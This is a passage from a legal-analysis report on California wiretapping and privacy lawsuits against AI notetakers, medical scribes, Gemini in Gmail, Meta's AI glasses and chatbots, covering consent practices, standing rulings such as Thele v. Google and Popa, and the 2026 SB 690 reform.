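The *Washington* plaintiffs added a federal Wiretap Act claim and proposed a nationwide class. The federal claim looks weaker than the one under section 632 because the doctor consented, so the patients would have to rely on the exception for crimes and torts. They can point to a separate wrong more easily than Tarra Chamberlain can in her suit against Granola, since sending medical information to another company is a different act from recording it. But a clinic presumably records a visit to write a note, and the theory fails if the CMIA permits the disclosure.

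Patients outside California have also sued. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reported in November on a Pennsylvania suit involving Abridge and Allegheny Health Network, a hospital group. The plaintiffs accuse health care providers of violating the state's wiretapping law, which, like California's, generally requires everyone's consent.

Ohio generally requires only one party's consent to record a conversation, and a suit there focuses more on how the recordings were used. A parent whose two children received care at Dayton Children's Hospital, including mental health services, says nobody disclosed that the hospital was using Abridge's AI notetaker. The suit accuses the hospital of letting Abridge use families' conversations to improve its products without proper consent, according to Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing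 patient conversations to train AI model*. The hospital said it strongly disputes the allegations.

The parent also alleges that the hospital had adopted Abridge in all its clinics by May 2025. Van Alstin cites a local television report from around that time that only about a quarter of the hospital's providers were using ambient AI. Both could be true if every clinic had the tool but most clinicians had not started using it. A lawyer defining a class would need to know which visits the hospital recorded.

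### How clinics ask for consent

Clinicians have good reasons to want these tools. Alston & Bird quote a study in which clinicians with AI scribes did 29.3% less after-hours work on records and saved a median of 2.6 minutes of note-writing for each appointment. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI Lawsuit Highlights Importance of Patient Consent* cites an October 2025 study of 263 clinicians in which the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study was not randomised, so other causes may explain part of the drop. Clinicians can get all of these benefits and still ask patients before recording, which takes a few seconds.

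Few patients seem to refuse to be recorded. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, a 2025 study, cites an evaluation at Kaiser Permanente in California that covered more than 2.5 million uses of an AI scribe. Fewer than 0.5% of patients refused where clinics had a standard way of notifying them, such as a sign or a spoken explanation. This suggests that a clinic would lose very few recordings by telling patients about them.

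It is weaker evidence that the other 99.5% agreed. A patient who doesn't refuse because they never read the sign has not consented. A sign in the waiting room could still help a clinic, because patients who did read it would have trouble claiming under section 632 that they expected no recording. The clinic would have to persuade a judge that people notice the sign, which is hard if it hangs among other posters.

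Satisfaction surveys do not fill this gap. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes*, a 2026 survey of patients who had experienced the technology, most respondents found it helpful and wanted their clinicians to use it again. But most were 70 or older, the response rate is unknown, and the survey had no questions about privacy or trust.

A signed consent form at registration could, with the right wording, also serve as the written authorisation that the *Washington* plaintiffs say is missing. But patients sign it along with all their other paperwork, perhaps months before the recorded visit. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, told Sisson that clinics should ask for this consent separately from other paperwork, and more than once. UC San Diego Health, which uses a scribe called Nabla, says it requires written consent every year and spoken consent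 at every visit.

UC San Diego rightly insists that everyone in the room give spoken consent. A husband who describes his wife's symptoms is taking part in the conversation, and a form she signed earlier does not cover him. Kaiser also says its care teams should ask the people accompanying a patient. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, a 2025 study of a pilot with a different scribe, clinicians confirmed consent with the patient and anyone else present before recording.

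Asking patients aloud at each visit for permission to record is the best protection against a section 632 claim. Abridge suggests that doctors say they will use "a tool that records our conversation" to help write the note, then ask whether that is okay. A patient who says yes has clearly agreed to be recorded. The script leaves out that another company receives the audio and how long that company keeps it, so it would be less useful against a claim about what Abridge does afterwards.

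*Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a 2026 study based on observation and interviews, found that many doctors struggled to answer patients' concerns about where the data goes, who can see it and what a breach would mean. The 2025 consent study cites research in which clinicians informed patients in different ways and at different times, and many were unsure what consent the rules required. These findings make it plausible that a health system could introduce a scribe widely before its doctors had settled on what to tell patients, though they do not show what happened at Sharp.

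Consent can also change during a visit. The 2026 study describes patients asking doctors to turn the scribe off partway through, or hesitating when the conversation turned to mental or sexual health. The issue is especially pressing for therapists, who increasingly use such tools, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). James Bigham, a family doctor in Wisconsin, told Medscape Medical News that he puts the recording device in view between himself and the patient, and pauses it if the patient doesn't want part of the conversation transcribed. In California, a doctor who kept recording after such a request would have difficulty relying on the patient's earlier consent.

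## An assistant switched on by default: Thele v. Google

Thomas Thele, a Gmail user, sued Google in late 2025. He alleges that in October 2025 Google turned on Gemini, its AI model, in people's Gmail, Chat and Meet accounts without asking them. Unlike Jose Saucedo, who found a note in his medical chart about the recording of his visit, Thele had no such record. On July 7, 2026, Judge Noel Wise of the federal court for the Northern District of California dismissed the proposed class action because Thele and a second plaintiff had not shown that Gemini had done anything with their own messages. She did not decide whether Google had violated CIPA. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint.

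### What Google allegedly switched on

Gemini was one of Gmail's "Smart features", and users originally had to opt in to it, according to the complaint as described by Wen, a lawyer at Covington. The plaintiffs say Google then turned Gemini on by default, and users had to disable it if they didn't want it. Thele says he did not turn the setting on and that nobody told him about the change, the National Law Review reported. He proposed a class of all US residents with Google accounts whose private communications Gemini had tracked since the change. Besides CIPA, his claims include intrusion upon seclusion and violations of the federal Stored Communications Act, which restricts access to stored messages, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

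A social media post with more than 6.5 million views had made a stronger accusation, that Google was using people's emails and attachments to train its AI. Google called such reports misleading and said it had not changed its policies. "We do not use your Gmail content to train our Gemini AI model," a spokesperson said, according to TechRepublic's *Google Faces Gmail Lawsuit Over Hidden AI Training Settings*. This statement and the lawsuit's claim that Gemini reads people's messages can both be true, although TechRepublic thought the statement contradicted the lawsuit. Software can read an email to summarise it without being trained on it.

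In January 2026, Google asked Judge Wise to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had not alleged that it accessed their data or that they had suffered any harm, according to *Google Moves To Toss Privacy Suit Alleging AI Spying* (Clough, 2026). This was an argument about standing, the requirement that a plaintiff in federal court show a concrete injury of their own.

### Why a broken law is not enough

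The US Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court has interpreted this to mean that a plaintiff must have suffered a real and personal injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Lost money or a broken leg easily qualifies. Harm to privacy is harder to show, because a person whose messages a company has secretly read may lose no money and may never find out.

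In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court told judges to ask whether a plaintiff's injury closely resembles a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had put a misleading notice in people's credit files saying they might be on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. People whose reports went to other businesses could sue because their injury resembled defamation, but the rest could not because nobody outside the company had seen the notice. Congress can let people sue over harms that courts previously ignored, but the justices said it cannot turn something harmless into an injury by passing a law.

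The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in California, applied this approach to tracking software in *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (Rakoff, 2025). Ashley Popa sued under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law after browsing a pet supply website that used Clarity, Microsoft's session-replay tool. Judge Jed Rakoff wrote that the software had gathered, at most, her pet-store preferences and the name of her street. He compared this tracking to a shop clerk watching which aisles customers visit, and contrasted it with a textbook example of intrusion upon seclusion, in which a man spends two weeks photographing his neighbour's bedroom through a telescope.

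Popa argued that anyone suing under a law that protects privacy has standing. She relied on *Jones v. Ford* (2023), in which the Ninth Circuit had said it was settled that violating such a law is a concrete injury. Rakoff answered that the question had not been clearly presented in *Jones*, and that "there existed no free-roaming privacy right at common law", only four separate privacy torts. A plaintiff has to show a harm similar to one covered by those torts.

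Dempsey, in *Ninth Circuit takes cautious approach to privacy and data security standing*, considers the court slightly more restrictive than some other federal appeals courts. But *Popa* is less of an obstacle to a suit about email than it may seem. The plaintiffs in *Jones* alleged that their Ford vehicles had copied all the text messages from their phones and stored them permanently, and Rakoff cited those facts as a reason *Jones* came out differently. An email to a friend is much closer to a text message than to a click on a bag of dog food. Rakoff also left room for claims about sensitive medical or financial information.

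*Thele* also differs from *Popa* because Google generally knows which account a message belongs to. The trial judge in *Popa* had noted that the plaintiff did not allege Microsoft could connect the data to her identity, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Won't Face Privacy Suit Over 'Session Replay,' Court Confirms*. If Thele had shown that Gemini read his private messages, he would have had a good argument that *Popa* did not bar his suit.

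### What Gemini could have read

Thele's complaint listed what someone could learn from a Google account, including medical and financial records, political and religious affiliations, and the identities of relatives. The plaintiffs said Gemini "could have" gleaned such information, but Wen quotes Judge Wise's finding that they did "not identify what – if any – personal data Gemini actually accessed or used".

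Nearly anyone's inbox contains something on that list, so the list is very little evidence of what happened to Thele's account. His proposed class had the same requirement, since it covered only people whose communications Gemini had tracked. Judge Wise wrote that the plaintiffs had not alleged that "their own data has been impacted by Gemini tracking", according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). She added that they had not noticed Gemini using their data, for example in targeted advertisements or personalised suggestions.

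The ruling conflicts with *Ambriz* less than it seems to. In *Ambriz*, Google's ability to use customers' calls for its own purposes was enough for a CIPA claim to go forward. *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, an article on a University of Maine law school site, argues that *Ambriz* and *Popa* present incompatible standards, one based on what a technology could do and the other on what it did. But the *Ambriz* plaintiffs alleged that Google's software actually transcribed their calls, and capability mattered only in deciding whether Google was an outsider to those calls. The Thele plaintiffs relied on capability at an earlier step, to show that Gemini had captured anything at all.

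The two lines of cases could still conflict in a suit over a routine conversation. A caller might allege that a vendor recorded her asking about a shop's opening hours and could use the recording for its own purposes. That might satisfy the capability test under section 631, but the vendor could argue under *Popa* that nothing "highly offensive" had happened to her.

### The off switch

The plaintiffs also asked for an injunction, a court order restraining Google's future conduct. This required them to show a "real or immediate threat" of future harm. Judge Wise held that they had not shown such a threat, because they could "eliminate any risk of future harm by disabling the feature".

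Her reasoning is sound for these two plaintiffs, who plainly know about the setting. But anyone who has learned enough about a default setting to sue over it can also turn it off, so the people who most need an injunction are those who don't know that they have anything to complain about. Because plaintiffs in federal court can't base standing on someone else's injury, nobody is well placed to challenge a default there while it is still in force.

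The plaintiffs could argue that the switch does not protect them. TechRepublic reported that users had to change settings in more than one place and that even security experts initially got it wrong. If Gemini kept processing messages after a user had apparently disabled it, the threat would continue. The plaintiffs could also argue that Google changed the default once and might do so again, but they would need evidence that this was likely.

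Someone who writes *to* a Gmail user has a better answer, because the sender cannot change the recipient's settings. In the 2013 litigation over Gmail advertising, Google argued that people with other email providers had impliedly consented to its scanning by exchanging messages with Gmail users. The judge rejected this argument because it "would eviscerate the rule against interception", according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). An outside sender would still have to show that Gemini had processed their messages, and would know even less than the account holder about whether it had.

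### Whether leaving a setting on is consent

Judge Wise considered users' ability to turn Gemini off only as protection against future harm. Her ruling therefore does not support an argument Google may eventually make, that users who could have disabled Gemini and did not agreed to it. A person who can turn the feature off today may not have known about it last October.

The plaintiffs now say that Google turned Gemini on by default while presenting it as opt-in, according to MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026). Silence is reasonable evidence of consent when users know what will happen if they do nothing, but poor evidence when a company changes a setting they had no reason to check. If Google's wording told people that they had to choose the feature, many would have understood that leaving the setting alone meant refusing it.

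Google's stronger argument would rely on the terms account holders accepted when they signed up. Judges have ruled differently on such terms. In the 2013 case, the judge found that a reasonable person could read Google's privacy policies without understanding that it intercepted emails to build profiles or target advertisements. In *Timothee v. Meta* (2026), people who had used food bank websites sued over a tracking tool that allegedly sent their information to Meta. According to Inside Class Actions, the judge found that they had consented by accepting policies that explicitly described this practice. Google would therefore need terms that a reader would recognise as covering an AI model going through their email. Under CIPA, it would also need consent from the other people in the conversation.

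### Meta's glasses and an admitted recording

A plaintiff who can identify a recording avoids most of Thele's difficulties. In the Otter case, Judge Lee found that recording and retaining private conversations was a plausible injury. A suit filed in California in October 2026, *Subia v. Meta Platforms*, makes a similar allegation about Meta's AI glasses, which are supposed to respond when the wearer says "Hey Meta". A user says that his pair recorded several of his conversations without his saying those words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*.

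Meta may find it hard to dispute that this happened to some users. It admitted the problem after a Reddit user noticed his glasses capturing conversations with other people, according to TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026). Levine's *Meta AI Glasses Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Meta says it has resolved the issue. A fix could weaken a request for an injunction, as Google's off switch could, but it would not affect damages for past recordings. The suit seeks $5,000 per violation under CIPA.

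Meta's best defence may be that the recording was an accident. CIPA's main provisions require intentional or willful conduct, and a recording caused by a fault in the software that listens for a phrase is much more plausibly accidental than one made by a voice agent built to answer calls. The defence would weaken if Meta knew about the fault and kept selling the glasses, or used the recordings after discovering how it got them. The plaintiff suing Meta has clearer evidence of injury than Thele but a harder argument about intent, since nobody doubts that Google meant to release Gemini in Gmail.

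In another suit over the glasses, filed in March 2026, the plaintiffs allege that Meta sent footage to contractors, who could view and label it for AI development. They cited Meta's advertising, which called the glasses "designed for privacy, controlled by you". On August 31, they expanded the case to cover people who had never worn the glasses but were recorded by them without their knowledge, according to Fortune (2026). The argument that users could have switched a feature off would not work against these bystanders, who have no setting to change.

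### Proving what a hidden assistant did

The plaintiffs in *Thele* could have supplied some of the missing facts themselves. According to the National Law Review, Thele did not identify the particular messages he had sent or received while the setting was on. He could have said, for example, that a clinic had emailed him test results on a certain date, without revealing the results.

He cannot see what happened to that email on Google's servers, but he may be able to show it indirectly. If Google states in its help pages that Gemini processes every incoming message when the feature is on, a judge could reasonably infer that it processed the one from the clinic. A summary of the email that Gemini wrote without being asked would be better evidence. But it would also help Google, because a user who saw the summary and left the feature on would have trouble claiming not to know about the feature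 after that.

The most direct evidence would be Google's internal records of what Gemini processed. Plaintiffs normally get such records in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, but a case dismissed for lack of standing usually ends before then. Law professor Eric Goldman made a related point about *Popa* in his blog post *Ninth Circuit Dismisses “Session Replay” Lawsuit*. He thought plaintiffs would rarely know of any additional harm, such as identity theft, when they filed their complaints.

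Companies have good reasons to want the requirement anyway. Without it, any Google account holder could start a nationwide class action over a new feature in their settings. Google would then face an expensive search of its systems and could owe $5,000 per violation, even if Gemini had never opened the plaintiff's mail. A press release on Mondaq welcomed *Popa* as a limit on "harm-free litigation".

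On the other side, Google knows what Gemini read and its users do not. A strict rule also favours companies that hide what their software does, because an assistant that works silently leaves users without the evidence that displayed summaries would give them. A similar lack of information counted against the vendor in *Gladstone*, but in *Thele* it counted against the plaintiffs.

It seems fair to require plaintiffs to describe their own messages and explain why the feature would have processed them. But requiring them to have seen an advertisement or suggestion based on those messages would go too far, because someone who secretly listens at a door has intruded even if he never mentions what he heard. Judge Wise gave advertisements and suggestions only as examples, so the amended complaint may not need them if it has better facts about how Gemini works.

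Plaintiffs have had little success with other ways of showing injury since *Popa*. In a case against the publisher Dotdash, the plaintiff said he had lost control over information about his online activity and had suffered anxiety. The judge found no traditional equivalent for the first injury and called the second "conclusory at best", according to Inside Class Actions' *Sensitive Search Terms Not Enough to Establish Article III Standing Under Popa* (2026). In *Timothee*, even allegations about financial hardship and disability did not give the food banks' users standing.

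Standing can also become a problem again when plaintiffs ask a judge to approve a class. In July 2026, the judge in *Lewis v. Magnite* refused to approve one under CIPA because the court would have had to examine whether each member had suffered a concrete injury, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Thele's proposed class is open to the same objection, because Gemini might have summarised an email about a cancer diagnosis for one member and only a promotional email for another.

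### What the dismissal left open

Judge Wise did not decide whether Google violated any of the laws the plaintiffs cited, whether it may turn on Gemini by default, or whether users consented. She also did not decide whether Gemini reads messages in transit, as a section 631 claim requires. The plaintiffs could have serious difficulty proving this if Gemini works on emails that have been in an inbox for days. The Stored Communications Act covers stored messages, but it exempts access authorised by the company that provides the service, which for Gmail is Google.

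A standing dismissal does not settle the merits, so plaintiffs can often bring the same state-law claims in state court, where the constitutional limit on federal courts does not apply. Bleicher and Landis think the plaintiff suing SoundHound chose a state court partly for this reason. A company that moves such a case to federal court must show that the case belongs there. If Google did so, it would have to defend the plaintiff's standing, and a successful argument that nobody was hurt would normally send the case back to state court.

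However, California's courts do turn away some uninjured plaintiffs. In *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022), the state's Court of Appeal rejected a job applicant's claim under a federal credit-reporting law because a defective disclosure form had caused him no concrete injury. A CIPA plaintiff can answer that section 637.2 expressly does not require actual damages. But even in state court, Thele would eventually have to prove that Gemini had read something of his, so the main advantage of suing there would be a better chance of reaching discovery first.

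### When the user is talking to the AI

Plaintiffs have also brought CIPA claims over the chatbots ChatGPT and Grok. Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, calls chatbots the law's most recent targets and suggests that the Otter ruling offers clues and complications for judges in these cases. The main complication is that Otter's bot listens to people talking to each other, while a person who types a question into ChatGPT is addressing the chatbot itself.

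The party exemption is little help to Google when Gemini reads a letter from one friend to another, because neither of them was writing to Google. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a much stronger claim to the exemption. ConverseNow lost a similar argument because Eliza Taylor thought she was talking to Domino's, but few ChatGPT users are mistaken about whose product they are using.

A plaintiff might reply that the user was talking to a program and that the company behind it was a separate listener. That argument is hard to reconcile with Judge Lin's view in *Ambriz* that Google acted through its technology. If she is right, OpenAI is presumably also acting through its software when the software answers a question.

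Allegations about training also help plaintiffs less here. Otter's alleged use of conversations to train its own models helped show that it was more than the host's tool. A company that is a party to the conversation does not need to argue that it was only a tool, and section 631 does not forbid a participant from using what it was told. A user who objects to OpenAI training on a private chat may have a better claim under a contract or another privacy law.

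Section 632 has no party exemption, but it covers only confidential communications. People who type to a chatbot that keeps a list of their past chats can hardly expect not to be recorded. Someone speaking to the software, however, might expect it to answer and then discard the audio. The app's disclosures about keeping recordings would matter a great deal.

The exemption protects only the company the user meant to address. If a chatbot's website also sent each question to an advertising company as the user typed it, that company would be an outsider, and the chatbot's maker could be liable under the fourth clause of section 631 for helping it. The exemption also would not clearly cover speech from people who hadn't chosen to address the chatbot, such as a flatmate whose phone call the microphone picks up while someone talks to ChatGPT in a shared kitchen.

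## What California changed in 2026: SB 690

An early draft of SB 690, a bill by Senator Anna Caballero, would have exempted any "commercial business purpose" from CIPA's main prohibitions, which could have ended most of the suits against AI vendors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much narrower version on September 30, 2026. It stops private plaintiffs from suing over "pen registers" on websites and apps, meaning tools that log addressing data but not the content of messages. It does not change sections 631, 632 or 632.7, the sections the AI suits are based on.

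### What the first draft would have done for ConverseNow

SB 690 began in February 2025 as a placeholder about a memorial to police officers, and Caballero replaced its contents in March. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB690 Latest Draft* (2025) added the same exemption to all three sections. It defined a commercial business purpose as processing personal information either to further a "business purpose" or in a way that consumers have a right to opt out of. Both ideas came from the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's 2018 general privacy law.

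The CCPA's long list of business purposes includes customer service, processing orders and payments, internal research for technological development, and improving a service that the business controls, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026).

Nearly everything Eliza Taylor accuses ConverseNow of doing is on that list, including taking her pizza order and using calls like hers to improve its system. The allegation about improving the system helped her under the capability test, but under the draft, ConverseNow could have cited that same use as a reason it was exempt. It would hardly have mattered whether the company was a tool or an outsider.

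Taylor's one remaining argument would have been that training a speech model was not necessary to sell her a pizza. The CCPA's definition covers only uses that are "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which a company collected the information, or to a compatible purpose. But a claim about training alone would probably have failed, because taking the order would still have been exempt and the clause of section 631 on using information applies only if the company obtained it unlawfully.

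The exemption would have similarly helped SoundHound, and perhaps a clinic that recorded patients to write medical notes. It would not have affected claims under other laws, so the Otter plaintiffs could have continued with their federal wiretap and Illinois voiceprint claims, and Jose Saucedo with his claim under California's medical confidentiality law.

The March 2025 draft also applied to any case pending on January 1, 2026. *Ambriz*, *Taylor* and the Otter litigation were all pending then.

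### How the bill shrank

The Senate passed the broad exemption 35–0 in June 2025, but the bill stalled in the Assembly. The law firm Troutman (2026) attributes the delay to objections that the bill would let companies invade people's privacy whenever they could name a commercial reason. According to Jones Day's *Legislature and Appellate Court Bring Clarity to California Invasion of Privacy Act* (2026), labour leaders and advocates for victims of domestic violence also worried about losing public enforcement tools.

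The privacy committee took up the bill in July 2026 and concluded in its analysis that the exemption covered more than its supporters seemed to intend. The supporters talked about websites, but the text applied to any recording or interception with a commercial purpose, and it removed criminal as well as civil liability. Caballero agreed to drop every change to sections 631, 632 and 632.7 and limit the bill to private suits over pen registers. According to GovBuddy, on August 28 the Assembly passed the new version 66–0 and the Senate agreed to it 39–0.

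### Pen registers

A pen register was originally a device that recorded the numbers dialled from a phone, but not what anyone said. California legislators were thinking mainly about the police when they added section 638.51 to CIPA in 2015. The section forbids anyone to install or use a pen register without a court order, with some exceptions.

Plaintiffs later argued that ordinary website software does the same thing. When someone visits a site, tracking software may send the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies a device's internet connection, to an advertising company. Most federal judges in California have accepted that such software can be a pen register, while most state trial judges have not. In August 2026, a state appeal court issued a tentative ruling on the question in *Variety Media, LLC v. Superior Court*. Jones Day reports that the judges thought the definition of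 a pen register could cover internet communications, but that the plaintiff's claim failed because an IP address shows where a communication came from, not where it is going.

The committee singled out these claims because they are very easy to bring and usually concern the normal operation of a website. A plaintiff doesn't need to show that anyone captured anything she wrote. The AI suits differ on this point because a voice agent or notetaker has to process what people say.

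### What the final law does

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. From then on, only the state's attorney general can sue a private company under CIPA over a pen register on a website, online application or mobile application. The conduct is still illegal, as WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) points out. Caballero could have made the law effective sooner by adding an urgency clause, as the committee suggested, but Shumaker's *California SB 690* (2026) notes that the bill had none.

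The law also applies to pending claims in suits filed during the two years before it takes effect, starting January 1, 2025. A pen register claim filed in December 2024 can apparently continue, while one filed a month later cannot. The committee expected that plaintiffs might challenge the retroactive part as unconstitutional, so it added a clause that keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes that part down.

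These changes don't remove a claim from the main AI cases. *California legislature advances SB 690* (Boven and Kim, 2026) lists wiretapping, computer-access and unfair competition claims among those that can still proceed. A plaintiff suing over a notetaker can no longer add a pen register claim over, for example, the connection data its app collects, but that matters little when the app also transcribed what she said.

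Plaintiffs in AI cases may still cite the bill's history to argue that legislators considered exempting commercial recording and decided against it. This argument is fairly weak, because legislators drop proposals for many reasons, and the committee said that section 631 needed "a more nuanced approach", not that it should stay as it is. The committee also wrote that courts have long applied the section's wording on messages in transit to online communications. Plaintiffs may use that to answer defendants who cite Judge Bybee's view that section 631 has not kept up with the internet. But he was writing about a different clause, the one on tapping, and a committee's opinion in 2026 is poor evidence of what legislators meant in 1967.

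### The sponsor's figures and the privacy groups' objections

The bill's sponsor, the Alliance for Legal Fairness, supplied the figures of about 600 suits in early 2025 and 4,000 eighteen months later. Sidley's *Consumer Class Actions Update* (2026) also attributes them to the bill's sponsors. The Alliance did not explain how it counted the suits. The figures appear to be running totals, which would mean an increase of about 3,400 suits, or nearly 190 a month. They include website tracking suits, so they don't show how quickly AI suits are growing.

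The Alliance's examples were mostly small organisations. One Los Angeles lawyer had targeted about 40 plumbing and air-conditioning companies around Sacramento on behalf of one plaintiff. The plaintiff was also a lawyer and had never been a customer of any of them. CalMatters (2026) interviewed the owner of a family solar business that faced a claim for more than $35,000 over its website.

The Alliance also said that in 64 class actions under CIPA related to health care, lawyers' fees averaged more than $2 million per case, while the average class member received $17.67. These figures are more relevant to AI cases, many of which are proposed class actions. The Alliance did not name the analysis behind them, but if they are roughly right, few callers in a case like *Taylor* should expect anything close to $5,000.

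A coalition of privacy, civil rights and consumer groups opposed the broad draft. It warned that a company could spy on people simply because it wanted their information "to train AI", and that baby monitors and smart televisions could listen to conversations at home. The warning about training was a fair reading of the draft, because the CCPA's list includes research and product improvement. Some of the coalition's other predictions, such as companies monitoring lawmakers during negotiations, were more speculative.

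The two sides also disagreed about whether the CCPA protects people enough without CIPA. The Alliance preferred the CCPA's approach, which generally lets a company collect data until a consumer opts out. It argued that people asked for consent usually click "I agree". The groups replied that people can opt out only with companies they know about. Their objection is especially strong for phone calls. When Taylor called Domino's, a browser setting that tells websites not to sell her data would not have helped her. The CCPA also doesn't let individuals sue over violations of its opt-out rules.

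That leaves enforcement to public officials. The Alliance told legislators that the attorney general had never used CIPA against online activity, and argued that this showed the law was never meant to cover the internet. The same fact suggests that the pen register provision may now go largely unenforced. According to CalMatters, another Assembly committee had warned in its analysis that the attorney general's office lacked the staff to police every website.

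Small businesses were the campaign's most visible supporters, but large technology companies also backed it. CalMatters names Meta, Amazon, Google and X among the supporters, and lists Chipotle among the companies that spent money on lobbying while the bill was in the Legislature. Google is a defendant in *Ambriz* and *Thele*, and Chipotle uses the voice agent at issue in the SoundHound suit. Their involvement helps explain why a bill about website lawsuits started with an exemption wide enough to cover recorded phone calls, though it doesn't make the plumbers' complaints less genuine.

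Some opponents, including the women's group UltraViolet, withdrew their objections after Caballero narrowed the bill. UltraViolet had been concerned about *Frasco v. Flo Health*, in which a jury found Meta liable under section 632 for collecting health information from users of a period-tracking app. Meta has appealed, and CalMatters reports that damages could reach $8 billion. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still disliked taking away anyone's right to sue over privacy.

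### Will plaintiffs move to section 631?

Defence lawyers expect plaintiffs who relied on pen register claims to use the wiretapping provision, section 631, instead. Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026) wrote the day after Newsom signed the bill that this was already happening in demand letters and new complaints (*Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*). They also expected plaintiffs to rewrite pending pen register claims as section 631 claims, and to bring more of them in arbitration, where defendants have fewer ways to penalise baseless claims.

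They gave no numbers, and no one has yet published a count of suits filed since the signing that could test the prediction. Some earlier evidence suggests that the move began before the law passed. Fisher Phillips' *Bill to Curb California Wiretapping Lawsuits Makes Progress* describes testimony that one man without a lawyer had sent an estimated tens of thousands of demand letters in two months, mostly citing section 631. The witness supported the bill, and one unusually prolific person is weak evidence about plaintiffs in general. The Alliance also told the committee that the first wave of website suits had relied on other sections of CIPA, so some plaintiffs would be returning to an old theory.

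Section 631 claims are harder to win. Jones Day notes that a plaintiff has to show the defendant obtained the *contents* of a communication, and an IP address is not content. Plaintiffs also have to meet the reading requirement that defeated the claim in *Gutierrez*. In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for a treatment provider whose website used Meta's tracking software, because the undisputed evidence was that Meta had not read or tried to read the plaintiff's communications in transit.

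These requirements could make AI tools more attractive targets for lawsuits. A plaintiff suing over a chatbot or voice agent can easily describe the contents, because she typed or spoke them, and the timing is easier to show when the software answers immediately. Lawyers who used to look for websites with tracking software could look for ones with AI chat boxes instead. Phone calls would take more effort, and meetings even more, because the plaintiff would need to be in one. If AI suits increase after January, SB 690 may be part of the reason.

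Plaintiffs can also sue under other states' laws. InfoLawGroup's *One Claim Down?* reports a growing number of tracking suits under Florida's wiretapping law, which SB 690 does not affect.

### What the governor asked for next

Newsom wrote in his signing letter, quoted by WilmerHale, that CIPA contains "other decades-old statutes that are also susceptible to abuse". Pan and colleagues say he called on the Legislature to revisit other parts of the law, and they think he clearly meant the wiretapping provision. Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits* says the request concerned additional *website tracking* claims. If legislators followed that description closely, they might not limit suits over phone calls.

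According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation End of Session Check-In* (2026), Newsom vetoed another privacy proposal that year, AB 1542, which would have banned companies from selling or sharing sensitive personal information with third parties. That bill concerned data companies already have, not whether they may record a conversation.

Further changes to CIPA have several supporters. Andrew Kingman, who founded the Alliance, told CalMatters that his coalition plans to seek reform of the wiretapping provisions. Caballero's spokesperson said the Legislature would probably need to return to the subject. The committee favoured targeted changes to section 631, though it considered them less urgent than the pen register problem. In the *Eating Recovery Center* ruling, Judge Chhabria called CIPA's language "a total mess" and suggested that legislators start again.

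SB 690 applies to conduct on an "internet website, online application, or mobile application". If a new bill used the same words to bar private suits under sections 631 and 632, it could end claims over much more than website tracking, including some against AI vendors. Otter's and Granola's notetakers are arguably online applications, as is Gemini in Gmail, and the scribe that allegedly recorded Saucedo runs on a doctor's phone. Taylor would have a better chance of keeping her claim because she phoned a restaurant.
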